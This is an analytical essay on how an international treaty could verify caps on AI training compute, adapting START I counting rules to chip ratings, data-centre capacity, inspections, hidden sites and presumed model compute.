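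The bureau still uses ratings to count shipments. In January 2026 it began considering licences case by case for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule covered Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's rating and faster memory. It also added memory speed, which the H20 had exploited, to the criteria. As a condition, the total TPP of a product shipped to China could not exceed half the total shipped to US customers. The regulations as of 26 August 2026, reproduced by CustomsMobile, required exporters of AI chips to state the total TPP in each licence application and attach a purchase order. The bureau would generally license no more than the quantity ordered.

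### Who would assign the ratings

START I's database covered about twenty types of missile, and a new type needed years of visible test flights. Nvidia alone now releases a new generation of AI chips about once a year, in several versions, and AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei make their own. If two governments negotiated a number for each chip, as Washington and Moscow did for missiles in 1987, their list would be out of date before they signed it. A formula works better, as START I's rule for new missile types did, because it can rate chips released after the agreement.

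Changing the formula takes longer when many governments have to agree. Critics had been suggesting alternatives to CTP since 1999. A committee of American officials and industry experts devised APP to replace it, and the United States and Japan proposed the new formula in 2005. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinates export controls, accepted it that December, and it took effect in the United States in April 2006. By contrast, the bureau revised its own 2022 rule in about a year. Changes under a treaty would probably be closer to the slower pace, and a cap would also need the agreement of China, which does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

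Manufacturers in effect rate their own chips. The 2023 rule uses the highest speed that the maker claims in a manual or brochure, and Intel publishes the Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) of its processors for exporters to look up. This works because makers like to advertise high speeds. Under a cap, a higher rating would use up more of the customer's allowance, so makers would have a reason to publish lower figures.

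Someone else would then have to test the chips. This is fairly easy for a chip on the open market, because a laboratory can buy one and run multiply-accumulate operations on it at full speed. The result is a minimum, as with a missile's flight test, because the maker may have disabled circuits that it can switch on later. Under the APP guide, a computer whose speed can be upgraded for a fee is rated as shipped, and its rating is recalculated after the upgrade. A cap meant to prevent breakout would have to count the higher speed from the start.

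Laboratories cannot buy chips that a company or a state makes only for its own use, so each side would have to show them to the other's inspectors, as START II would have required for bombers. A default rating would give makers a reason to cooperate, and American law has a similar rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in the most restricted class unless the designer or the packaging company is approved, or the chip has few enough transistors to be exempt.

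No government has proposed such a default for a cap, but an unrated chip's count could be its silicon area multiplied by the highest performance density of any known chip. If that known chip were the H100, an unrated chip of 800 mm² would count as about 15,600 TPP until its owner allowed a test.

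## Charging a data centre for what its chips could compute

A chip's rating is a speed, while a cap on training limits an amount of work. To get from one to the other, a regulator needs the number of chips in a facility and the length of time they could have run. It could then charge the facility for all the computing its chips could have done in that time, much as START I charged a silo with the full number of warheads agreed for its missile:

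attributed compute = number of chips × rated speed × length of the period × agreed utilization

The rated speed comes from the type of chip, as under export controls. The parties negotiate the agreed utilization once, as a share, and apply it to every facility, so nobody has to measure how busy the chips were. No government limits computing this way, and no published treaty draft appears to contain the whole formula, but existing rules and drafts contain most of its parts.

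### Ten thousand H100s for thirty days

Suppose a treaty caps every training run at 10^25 FLOP, and a company trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, and 30 days is 2.592 million seconds. At full utilization the charge is

10,000 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

more than two and a half times the cap. If the chips averaged 35% of their peak speed, the run actually took about 9 × 10^24 FLOP and stayed under the cap. The company broke the limit on paper only.

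The regulator could prevent such disputes by limiting the number of chips in advance. Nobody could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP within 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at a facility with fewer than

10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 7,776,000) ≈ 1,300 chips,

however well its engineers used them. The company in the example would have to give up 87% of its chips to gain that assurance for everyone else.

A lower agreed utilization would allow more chips but weaken the assurance:

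| Agreed utilization | Chips allowed | Most they could do in 90 days at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,286 | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 50% | 2,572 | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 35% | 3,674 | 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

No large training run gets close to full speed, so the right-hand column exaggerates the danger. The practical risk is that an owner's engineers get a larger share of full speed from the chips than the agreed figure. If that figure were 35%, a company that reached 60% could exceed the cap by about 70% without adding a chip. START I's 40% floor for new missiles was a similar compromise.

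Assuming full utilization gives an upper limit only if the treaty also fixes the number format. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so if the cap counted both kinds of operation equally, a facility with 1,300 chips could do 2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, and the safe number of chips would fall to about 650. A cap in FLOP would need an equivalent of the bit-length factor in the export rating. Newer chips that work with 4-bit numbers would double the gap between formats again.

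### Lines drawn in rated speed

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, came close to treating a data centre the way START I treated a missile. Companies had to tell the US government about any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s, if its machines were in one data centre and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. This applied regardless of what the cluster was used for or how busy it was. Companies also had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The order set no limit on computing power, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

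Some treaty drafts go further and ban or license clusters above a certain speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which set computing thresholds. Two of those four, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, limit both the speed of a cluster and the compute used in a training run.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a little less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing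 power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

The last column of the table shows how long a cluster exactly at each line would take to reach the matching limit on a training run, if it ran at its full rated speed on 16-bit numbers.

| Rule or proposal | Line for a cluster, FLOP/s | Roughly, in H100s | Limit for a run, FLOP | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
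| US order of 2023, reporting | 10^20 | 100,000 | 10^26 | 12 days |
| Aguirre, ban | 10^20 | 100,000 | 10^27 | 116 days |
| Aguirre, licence | 10^18 | 1,000 | 10^25 | 116 days |
| Miotti and colleagues, ban | 10^19 | 10,000 | 10^27 | 3.2 years |
| Miotti and colleagues, licence | 10^17 | 100 | 10^25 | 3.2 years |
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | 10^22 | 7 days |
| Scher and colleagues, ban on the run | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | 10^24 | 2 years |

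Each pair of limits therefore implies an amount of compute to attribute to a cluster. Under the plan by Miotti and colleagues, a cluster just below either threshold would need more than three years at full speed to exceed the limit on a training run, so an inspector could rule out a forbidden run for that long by counting the chips, without seeing any records. A cluster just below the threshold in the US order could have done a 10^26-operation run in less than two weeks, and the government would have had to rely on the developer to report it.

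Scher and colleagues' draft has the most detailed counting rules. It adds up the ratings of all the chips in a cluster, in the same unit as the export controls. A cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, is also over the limit, whatever its speed. This would catch some chips that designers have built around a speed rating. Fourteen of Nvidia's H20s have about the combined rating of two H100s, but at 96 gigabytes each they would exceed the memory limit. The draft counts a run's compute as the 16-bit equivalent or the number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the count by switching to shorter numbers.

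Other clauses resemble START I's treatment of launchers. Each country would have 120 days to file a register of its clusters, listing the location, type, number and connections of the chips, and would update it every 90 days. It would announce transfers of chips two weeks ahead. Broken or surplus chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

Cloud computing companies could apply nearly the whole formula to the customers who rent their chips. In the audits that Avellar and Grunewald propose, a provider would multiply the peak speed of each customer's chips by their number, the seconds they were active and their utilization. If it could not measure utilization, it could apply a default figure to the hours it had billed. It would then check the sum for all customers against its total billed hours, and would report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald have in mind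 a possible American condition on how much computing foreign providers may sell. They do not suggest a value for the default, which would be an attributed number in the full sense, since a customer who left rented chips idle would be charged with as much computing as one who kept them busy.

### What inspectors would have to see

Counting chips is much less intrusive than measuring their work.

| | Charging for capacity | Measuring the work |
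|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number, type, serial numbers | The same |
| Connections | Which chips can exchange data, and how fast | The data that passes between them |
| Work | Nothing | Logs of every job, with code and data for a sample |
| Equipment | A means of testing that a chip is genuine and works | Secure chips or sensors, and separate trusted computers for re-running jobs |
| Main way to cheat | Keep chips that the register omits | Falsify records or disguise a job |

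Baker and colleagues would have inspectors check a declared training run by repeating parts of it on a small cluster that both sides trust. Inspectors would then check that all the declared jobs add up to the total computing the site's chips could have done. This second step requires an estimate of the best utilization each kind of job can reach, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. Sensors outside the chips are the easiest to install, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that power readings alone constrain the amount of computing only weakly.

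Inspectors who only count chips still have to guard against an owner who keeps extra chips at a declared site, or who moves declared chips to a secret site and leaves dummies behind. To find extra chips, Baker suggests counting the chips in the server rooms, comparing the building with its declared floor plan, and watching the exits so that nobody can move chips from a room that hasn't been inspected to one that has. To detect dummies, inspectors could use the random serial number checks proposed for export controls.

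If a company had replaced 1,000 of its 10,000 chips with dummies, tests on 29 random chips would find at least one dummy 95% of the time. If it had replaced only 100, inspectors would need about 300 tests for the same confidence. Avellar and Grunewald propose a cheaper method for export controls, in which an owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship particular chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. This would disrupt a data centre little, since operators already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips. Under a treaty, each side could send the chips to a neutral laboratory, provided the owner could first erase any data on them.

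A regulator could also combine the two methods by charging every chip at full utilization except in periods for which its owner opened the records. Suppose the company with 10,000 H100s let inspectors verify its jobs for 20 of the 30 days and kept the other ten secret. If the records confirmed 35% utilization, the charge would be 6 × 10^24 FLOP for the 20 days and 8.6 × 10^24 for the ten, or about 1.5 × 10^25 in all, down from 2.6 × 10^25. Each owner could decide how much to keep secret, accepting a higher charge for more secrecy, and a military data centre could refuse all access and take the full charge. Regulators could start with the measurements that already work and add others as the technology improved.

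### Baker's case for learning from arms control

The idea of borrowing from nuclear treaties is older than the current calls for a cap. In 2023 Baker reviewed how nuclear agreements dealt with the obstacles an AI treaty would probably face, and concluded that, with preparation, most would be no harder than ones governments had already overcome. Secrecy is the clearest example. Nearly all countries report the locations of their nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons. Washington and Moscow gave each other the locations of their missile bases, which are more sensitive than the locations of data centres.

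The second obstacle is cost. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting large AI data centres at or below what countries already accept for nuclear inspections. The third obstacle is the lack of precedent and legal authority, which governments overcame in nuclear arms control by starting small. The first IAEA inspection system covered only research reactors. It was later extended to all declared facilities, and from the 1990s the IAEA also looked for undeclared ones. Washington and Moscow likewise accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of strategic ones.

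Baker's report concentrates on chips with built-in features that let inspectors verify their use, and does not propose attribution. Its main condition is that engineers develop ways to do this without exposing secrets, and three years later those methods are still not ready. The report also recommends that governments start with an incomplete system they can extend, and a count of chips fits that well. Counting would put in place the registers, inspectors and legal powers that measurement would need later.

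Baker's evidence is limited because it comes from cases in which governments wanted an agreement enough to accept its burdens, and Baker wrote that AI security was then a low priority for most governments. The objects in those cases also differ from computing power in several ways that affect the count.

### A stock and a flow

A treaty can count warheads on a given day, but a total for computing depends on the period measured. The formula therefore multiplies the amount of hardware by time. Inspectors then have to confirm only that the number of chips has not grown between visits.

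A limit on chips, though, sets a minimum time for a forbidden run rather than a permanent ceiling on computation. An SS-18 with room for ten warheads could never carry more than ten, but a data centre's total computation grows the longer it runs. A facility with 1,300 chips cannot do 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, but at 35% utilization it would get there in about 260. Its engineers could save the unfinished model at the end of one accounting period and continue in the next.

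Scher and colleagues accept this. They calculate that 16 H100s, working with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilization, would need two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP at which their ban starts, and call this "somewhat impractical". Whether two years is long enough depends on how fast training methods improve. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer who waited one year could train an equally capable model on the same 16 chips in eight months, and one who waited two years could do it in less than three months.

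Regulators would have to keep lowering the number of chips they allow, whereas export officials raised their thresholds as computers improved. Scher and colleagues would instead ban research into better training methods, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

### Several sites, one training run

Suppose a company splits its 10,000 H100s evenly among eight sites, 1,250 at each. Every site passes the 90-day test. If all eight are used together on one model at 35% utilization, they perform 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, nearly three times the cap. The 2023 US order would have had the same gap, since it covered only machines in a single data centre.

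One reply is to define a site by its connections. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they stand in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. An inspector can check the first two physically, for instance by tracing the cables that leave a building. The third depends on how the chips are used, so checking it would require the records that attribution was meant to make unnecessary. The draft also forbids countries from splitting clusters to get below the threshold or rotating chips among sites.

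The 25-gigabit cutoff works only while large training runs need fast links. Koopmanschap and Barten expect training over slower links to make any given threshold harder to enforce, and Scher and colleagues would restrict research on such methods. A new algorithm, as well as a new chip, could undermine a treaty that relied on this test.

The other reply is to add up all the chips in a country, as START I did with warheads. START I set no limit for individual missile bases, so moving missiles between them did not change the count. A national total would also be the same whether the chips stood in one building or eight. It would avoid a problem that Avellar and Grunewald raise about auditing cloud customers, who could spread a large job over several providers. They suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. If the treaty counted chips toward the total of the country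 where they stood, the customer's identity would not affect the count.

However, a national total cannot enforce a limit on single training runs. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP within 90 days anywhere in a country, the treaty would have to limit that country to 1,300 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Attribution is therefore much better suited to capping each country's total computing capacity than to capping training runs. For training runs, it can clear small, isolated sites without further inspection, but large sites would need measurement.

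### Sites that nobody declares

Neither method can count chips at a site that inspectors don't know about. The IAEA has had the same problem with nuclear facilities. Baker lists Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria as countries that built secret nuclear facilities while under agreements designed mainly to check declared ones, and the agency's routine inspections did not find them. Iraq did some of the secret work in buildings next to those that inspectors visited. Negotiators had assumed that national intelligence agencies would discover secret plants and report them.

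Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how detectable data centres of different sizes are. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment on a building of only about 2,000 square metres, which is unusual enough to spot in satellite images. One with 1,000 chips can use the kind of cooling units found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container. The table shows how long a secret site of each size would need, at 35% utilization, to reach two possible caps.

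| H100s at the site | How visible it is | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 3 days | 11 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable, unless the owner disguises it | 33 days | 9 years |
| 1,000 | Resembles many ordinary buildings | 11 months | 91 years |
| 100 | No distinctive outward sign | 9 years | 900 years |

If satellites reliably found every site with 10,000 chips or more, a cap of 10^27 could last several years despite some hidden sites, but a site too small to find could break a cap of 10^25 within a year. Better training methods would shorten the higher cap's useful life. The 10,000-chip detection limit is uncertain because it depends largely on one open-source study, in which a computer program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap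 and Barten say that with deliberate concealment nobody can rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

Attribution offers one partial remedy that does not depend on finding buildings. A treaty could count every chip an owner had received toward that owner's total until the owner proved that it had destroyed the chip or passed it on, as START I counted launchers until their owner had eliminated them. A company that moved 1,000 chips to a secret site would still have them in its total. It could use them there without inspection, but hiding them would not free any room under the cap.

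The remedy covers new chips best, because a few factories make nearly all of them and inspectors could record each chip as it left. Chips already in use are harder to cover. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to particular companies. Another 1.1 million were in Chinese hands, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the remainder and leave about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for a hundred secret sites of 10,000 chips each, so a treaty would need an opening inventory and the right to inspect suspicious undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues include both, along with protection for whistleblowers.

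### Chips that run finished models

Companies use many of their AI chips for inference, which means running finished models to answer users' questions. A full charge counts these chips the same as chips used for training. If the treaty limited a facility to 1,300 chips because chips can be used to train new models, it would also stop the facility from running an old model on 10,000 chips. Companies would fight the treaty because it restricted services that its drafters may consider harmless.

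START I counted bombers as carrying fewer warheads than they could, and a compute cap could give inference chips a similar discount. The discount should be judged by how quickly the owner could break the cap by switching all of those chips to training. The table starts from the 90-day limit and applies the two discounts that a B-52H received, plus one in between.

| Each inference chip counts as | Treaty precedent for a B-52H with 20 missiles | Chips allowed | Time to 10^25 FLOP if all switch, at full speed |
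|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | START II, 20 counted as 20 | 1,286 | 90 days |
| 1/2 | START I, 20 counted as 10 | 2,572 | 45 days |
| 1/10 | None | 12,860 | 9 days |
| 1/20 | New START, 20 counted as 1 | 25,720 | 4.5 days |

Each discount shortens the warning time in proportion. START I discounted bombers because they were slow, but an owner can switch an inference chip to training in much less than a day. The treaty's other safeguard, a limit on how many bombers received the discount, would work better. If a facility could count at most 1,000 inference chips at half value, it could have those and 786 chips at full value, and would need 65 days to reach 10^25 FLOP after switching them all to training. But the 500 extra chips would add little capacity for a company that serves millions of users.

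A conversion rule would lower the charge only after the owner had changed the hardware. Scher and colleagues point out that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so slow cables would confine a cluster to inference. If the company rewired its 10,000 H100s into 625 groups of 16, with only slow links between the groups, the treaty could charge each group separately and the company could keep all its chips. One group could do 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days at full speed, about 1% of the cap. This would be more lenient than the draft by Scher and colleagues, which treats all chips in one place as a single cluster.

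The rule would be only as reliable as the inspections. If the company put the fast cables back, its 10,000 chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in 12 days at full speed, or 33 days at 35% utilization. Inspectors would have to return before the company had time to rewire the site and finish training, or else seal the network equipment and watch it with cameras. If they visited every 30 days and made no allowance for rewiring time, they could safely treat a site as converted only if it had no more than about 3,900 chips. Switching chips off would be a more reliable conversion. The draft requires this wherever inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing, with continuous checks that they stay off, and a treaty could reasonably count such chips as zero. Software that slows a chip down should earn a smaller reduction in the count, since Scher and colleagues expect that owners could bypass the security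 features of current chips.

Slow cables would also hamper some inference. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so operators spread them over many chips joined by fast links. Nvidia sells a server for this work that joins 72 chips, more than four times the 16-chip line. A line high enough to permit these servers would also allow larger groups of chips to train together.

The main limit on any discount is that inference can itself advance AI. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for their inference to bring superintelligence much closer, but warned that monitoring would get harder as models improved. Since then, models have come to write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. A company could run thousands of copies of a finished model to design the next one, on chips that the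 treaty counted at half value or exempted because of their slow cables.

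## Charging a model for the compute its type is presumed to have used

A cap on chips limits what a company could train, but it doesn't show how much compute went into any particular model. START I counted every SS-18 missile as ten warheads, and a regulator could likewise count every model of a given type as an agreed number of FLOP, however much compute its developer used. The closest existing rule is a European Union presumption that covers one narrow case.

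### What a finished model gives away

A trained model is a file of numbers called parameters, or weights. Some developers publish the file, so anyone can count the parameters. Companies that don't publish it usually keep its size secret too. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) covers 55 models, nine of them closed, and lists the size of all nine as "Unknown".

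Outsiders also know when a company released a model and how well it scores on benchmarks (standard tests), but not how much data the developer used, how many runs it started and threw away, or how much training followed the main run. That later training can change a model substantially. Kaplan compares OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a combined index of ability. Much of the difference probably comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The parameter count and pretraining loss don't show how much computing that stage took.

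Such details may stay private even when a company gives evaluators access to them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluation group access to internal data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Developers feed text to a model in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a standard language model, the usual estimate is:

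training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 10^11 parameters (100 billion) and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens (15 trillion) therefore needs

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

An outsider who can count the parameters still lacks the number of tokens. A treaty could supply it by fixing a ratio. The model in the example had 150 tokens per parameter, and if the parties agreed to presume 150 for every model, the charge would depend on size alone:

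attributed compute = 6 × parameters × (150 × parameters) = 900 × parameters²

| Parameters | Presumed tokens | Charge, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^12 | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 4 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^13 | 1.4 × 10^26 |

START I's 40% floor for new missiles did much the same with throw-weight.

Missile designers could depart only so far from the presumed figure, because a warhead can only be so light. AI developers can depart from it much further. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list the size and training data of six small language models without naming them. The last column of the table instead presumes that every model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the most that any of the six used.

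| Model | Parameters, billions | Tokens, trillions | Tokens per parameter | Estimated compute, FLOP | Charge at 36 trillion tokens, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.6 | 36 | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| D | 1.54 | 18 | 11,700 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| E | 1.7 | 36 | 21,200 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| F | 2.5 | 12 | 4,800 | 1.8 × 10^23 | 5.4 × 10^23 |
| G | 2.6 | 10 | 3,800 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 5.6 × 10^23 |
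| A | 3.8 | 3.3 | 870 | 7.5 × 10^22 | 8.2 × 10^23 |

Tokens per parameter vary by a factor of about 70, and the largest model used the least compute, so no single ratio fits every model. A ratio of 150 would count Model C at about 1/400 of the compute it used. A ratio of 60,000 would count Model C correctly, but it would count the model with 10^11 parameters at 400 times the compute it used.

Presuming a fixed amount of data works better for these six. The charge is never too low and at most eleven times too high. This is closer to START I's flight-test rule, since it presumes the largest demonstrated load for everyone. It would fail if a developer secretly trained on more than 36 trillion tokens, and it leaves out reinforcement learning.

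Both rules also depend on the right parameter count. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. If a model used one parameter in eight, a fixed-data charge based on all the parameters in its file would be eight times too high.

### How well outsiders can estimate

Epoch AI maintains a public database of models and their training compute, and its *Estimation* explains how staff fill in figures that developers have not published. They prefer to count operations with the formula above, using only the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. When they can't do that, they estimate from the hardware used. For the image model ImageGPT, the developer reported about 2,500 days of work by one V100 chip, whose peak speed is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At an assumed utilization of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

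Analysts who know neither a model's training data nor its hardware can estimate its training compute from benchmark scores. They fit a curve through the scores of models whose compute is known, then read off how much compute would produce this model's score.

Epoch AI grades its confidence in each entry and gives a 90% interval for each grade, which is a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". GPT-4 is graded "Speculative" because its estimate rests on second-hand reports about its chips and training time. At that grade, an estimate of 10^25 FLOP has an interval from 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26. Negotiators could charge a model the top of its interval, as START I charged most Soviet missiles the most warheads they had been tested with, but a 31-fold overcount is much harder to accept than a twofold or threefold one.

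Doubtful cases are common. When the Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as its guide to what counts as a general-purpose model, the technology news site The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 that might be above it.

The estimates can also be wrong for the best-known models, and a model's release date seems to be a poor guide to its compute. Epoch AI estimated that the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. *Anthropic Makes a Rare Disclosure of Its Loss Curves* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Machine Heart, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that people often overestimate the company's training compute and that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP.

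The announcement led at least one careful estimator to lower an earlier guess. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov explained an earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. That figure fits a model with 650 billion active parameters, trained on 120 tokens per active parameter. Nesov now guesses 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives about 7 × 10^25. Anthropic has published neither number, and changing both cut the estimate to about a quarter. A treaty that had fixed the ratio at 120 would have charged the smaller model 1.5 × 10^26, putting it over a 10^26 threshold that it had probably not crossed.

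### The Commission's default

The only existing rule that presumes a model's compute is in the same European guidelines, which are not legally binding. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

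Many modifiers don't know that figure. If they cannot be expected to know it and cannot estimate it either, the Commission replaces it with a default:

| Original model | Presumed training compute, FLOP | Modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model "with systemic risk" | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Any other general-purpose model | 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

When a company does not know how much compute trained the model it is modifying, the default is the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk or the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models, depending on the model's type. The original therefore counts as if it had only just entered its class. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If it knows the true figure, it escapes the duties, because it used less than a third of that figure (2 × 10^25). If it does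 not know, it has to accept them, because it used more than a third of the 10^25 default (about 3.3 × 10^24).

A low presumption is stricter here because it lowers the threshold at which a modifier takes on obligations. A cap would instead need a presumed figure near the top of each class, and the highest class has no upper limit. The Commission could avoid this problem because its default decides only who has to file documents and assess risks, and nobody adds the presumed figures to a total.

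### One number for a whole family

SALT II's type rule suggests another approach, which is to charge every model in a family for the largest training run known for any member. Suppose a developer sells three models under one name, with the sizes in the first table, and the formula is right for each. Training all three took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The family rule would charge each one 1.4 × 10^26, or 4.3 × 10^26 in all. The smallest would be charged 400 times what it used. If the cap were 10^25 per model, the rule would count the two smaller models as over the cap, though both were within it.

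The Soviet Union had a similar complaint about its single-warhead SS-18s, but it could not escape the count by renaming the missile, because SALT II required measurable changes before a missile counted as a new type. A developer could do this with a model, since version names are a marketing decision. According to Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss and scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. The treaty's definition of a type would determine whether they count as one type or three.

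The rule would also give developers a reason not to disclose their training compute. The treaty parties could watch each other's missile tests, but a large training run becomes "known" only if the developer reports it or somebody leaks it. A company that published its figures would therefore raise the charge on its whole family of models.

Ancestry would be a better basis than names for grouping models into types. The Commission treats a large pretraining run and everything the same developer later does to the result as one model. A treaty could charge the pretraining run once and add later training as it happened. Inspectors with access to the weights could probably check whether one model descends from another, since light further training changes most weights only slightly. Charging by ancestry would remove the triple charge in the example, but the figures for later training would have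 to come from the developer's records.

In distillation, a developer trains a new, smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The two need not share any weights, so the smaller model's descent can't be traced through them. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call this a loophole and would count the larger model's training too. They report that the Commission's draft guidelines did so. From the larger model, the final version counts only the compute used to generate non-public training data, including any samples the developer discards. If training the large model took 10^26 FLOP, and generating the data and training the small one together took 10^24, the small one counts as 10^24.

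Casper and colleagues suggest that lawmakers might regulate developers or model families instead of single models, because closely related models often behave alike. They do not say how to decide which models belong to the same family.

### Old numbers, free copies and late discovery

START I's numbers could stay fixed for fifteen years because a warhead in 2009 was about as destructive as one in 1994. But training a model to a given ability takes fewer FLOP every year. At the threefold annual gain cited earlier, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could be matched three years later by one trained with 3.7 × 10^24. Anyone who inferred the newer model's compute from its benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to older models, would charge it 27 times the compute it used. Epoch AI limits this error by fitting recent models only to others of similar efficiency, but under a cap someone would have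 to keep refitting the curve.

A charge based on size does not drift in this way, since it counts operations, but the cap becomes looser in effect as runs within it produce more capable models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission must adjust its 10^25 threshold when technology requires it, and Casper and colleagues recommend revisiting such thresholds every three or six months. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better methods, but the parties would need to know how efficient each developer's methods were, which developers guard closely. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter concluded from Anthropic's announcement that secret projects would be easier than advocates of a pause had assumed, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

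Missile negotiators never had to deal with copying. A second SS-18 added ten real warheads, but a second copy of a model takes no training compute. If the treaty charged every copy, a company that ran one model in ten data centres would have a single training run counted ten times. If it charged only the original developer, a thief or a downloader would gain the model's abilities without adding anything to their own total. Casper and colleagues would exempt openly available models because anybody can start from them. They suggest an exception for models the developer released within, say, the previous six months, so that it cannot publish a half-finished model and then continue training it without counting the earlier compute. For stolen weights the treaty would have to limit possession, which is very hard to check because a model with 10^11 parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up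 200 gigabytes and fits on a memory card.

Even a correct charge comes late, because training is over by the time anyone can examine the model. The owner of an illegal silo can blow it up in view of a satellite, but deleting a model file doesn't prove that no other copies exist. Some models are never released, which leaves outsiders nothing to charge. Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic built between August and November 2026 and had not released by early December.

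Advance notice is a partial answer. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the large pretraining run starts, since they have to reserve the chips anyway, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026 by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These powers work on companies that want European customers, but a government training models for its own use has no such reason to comply.

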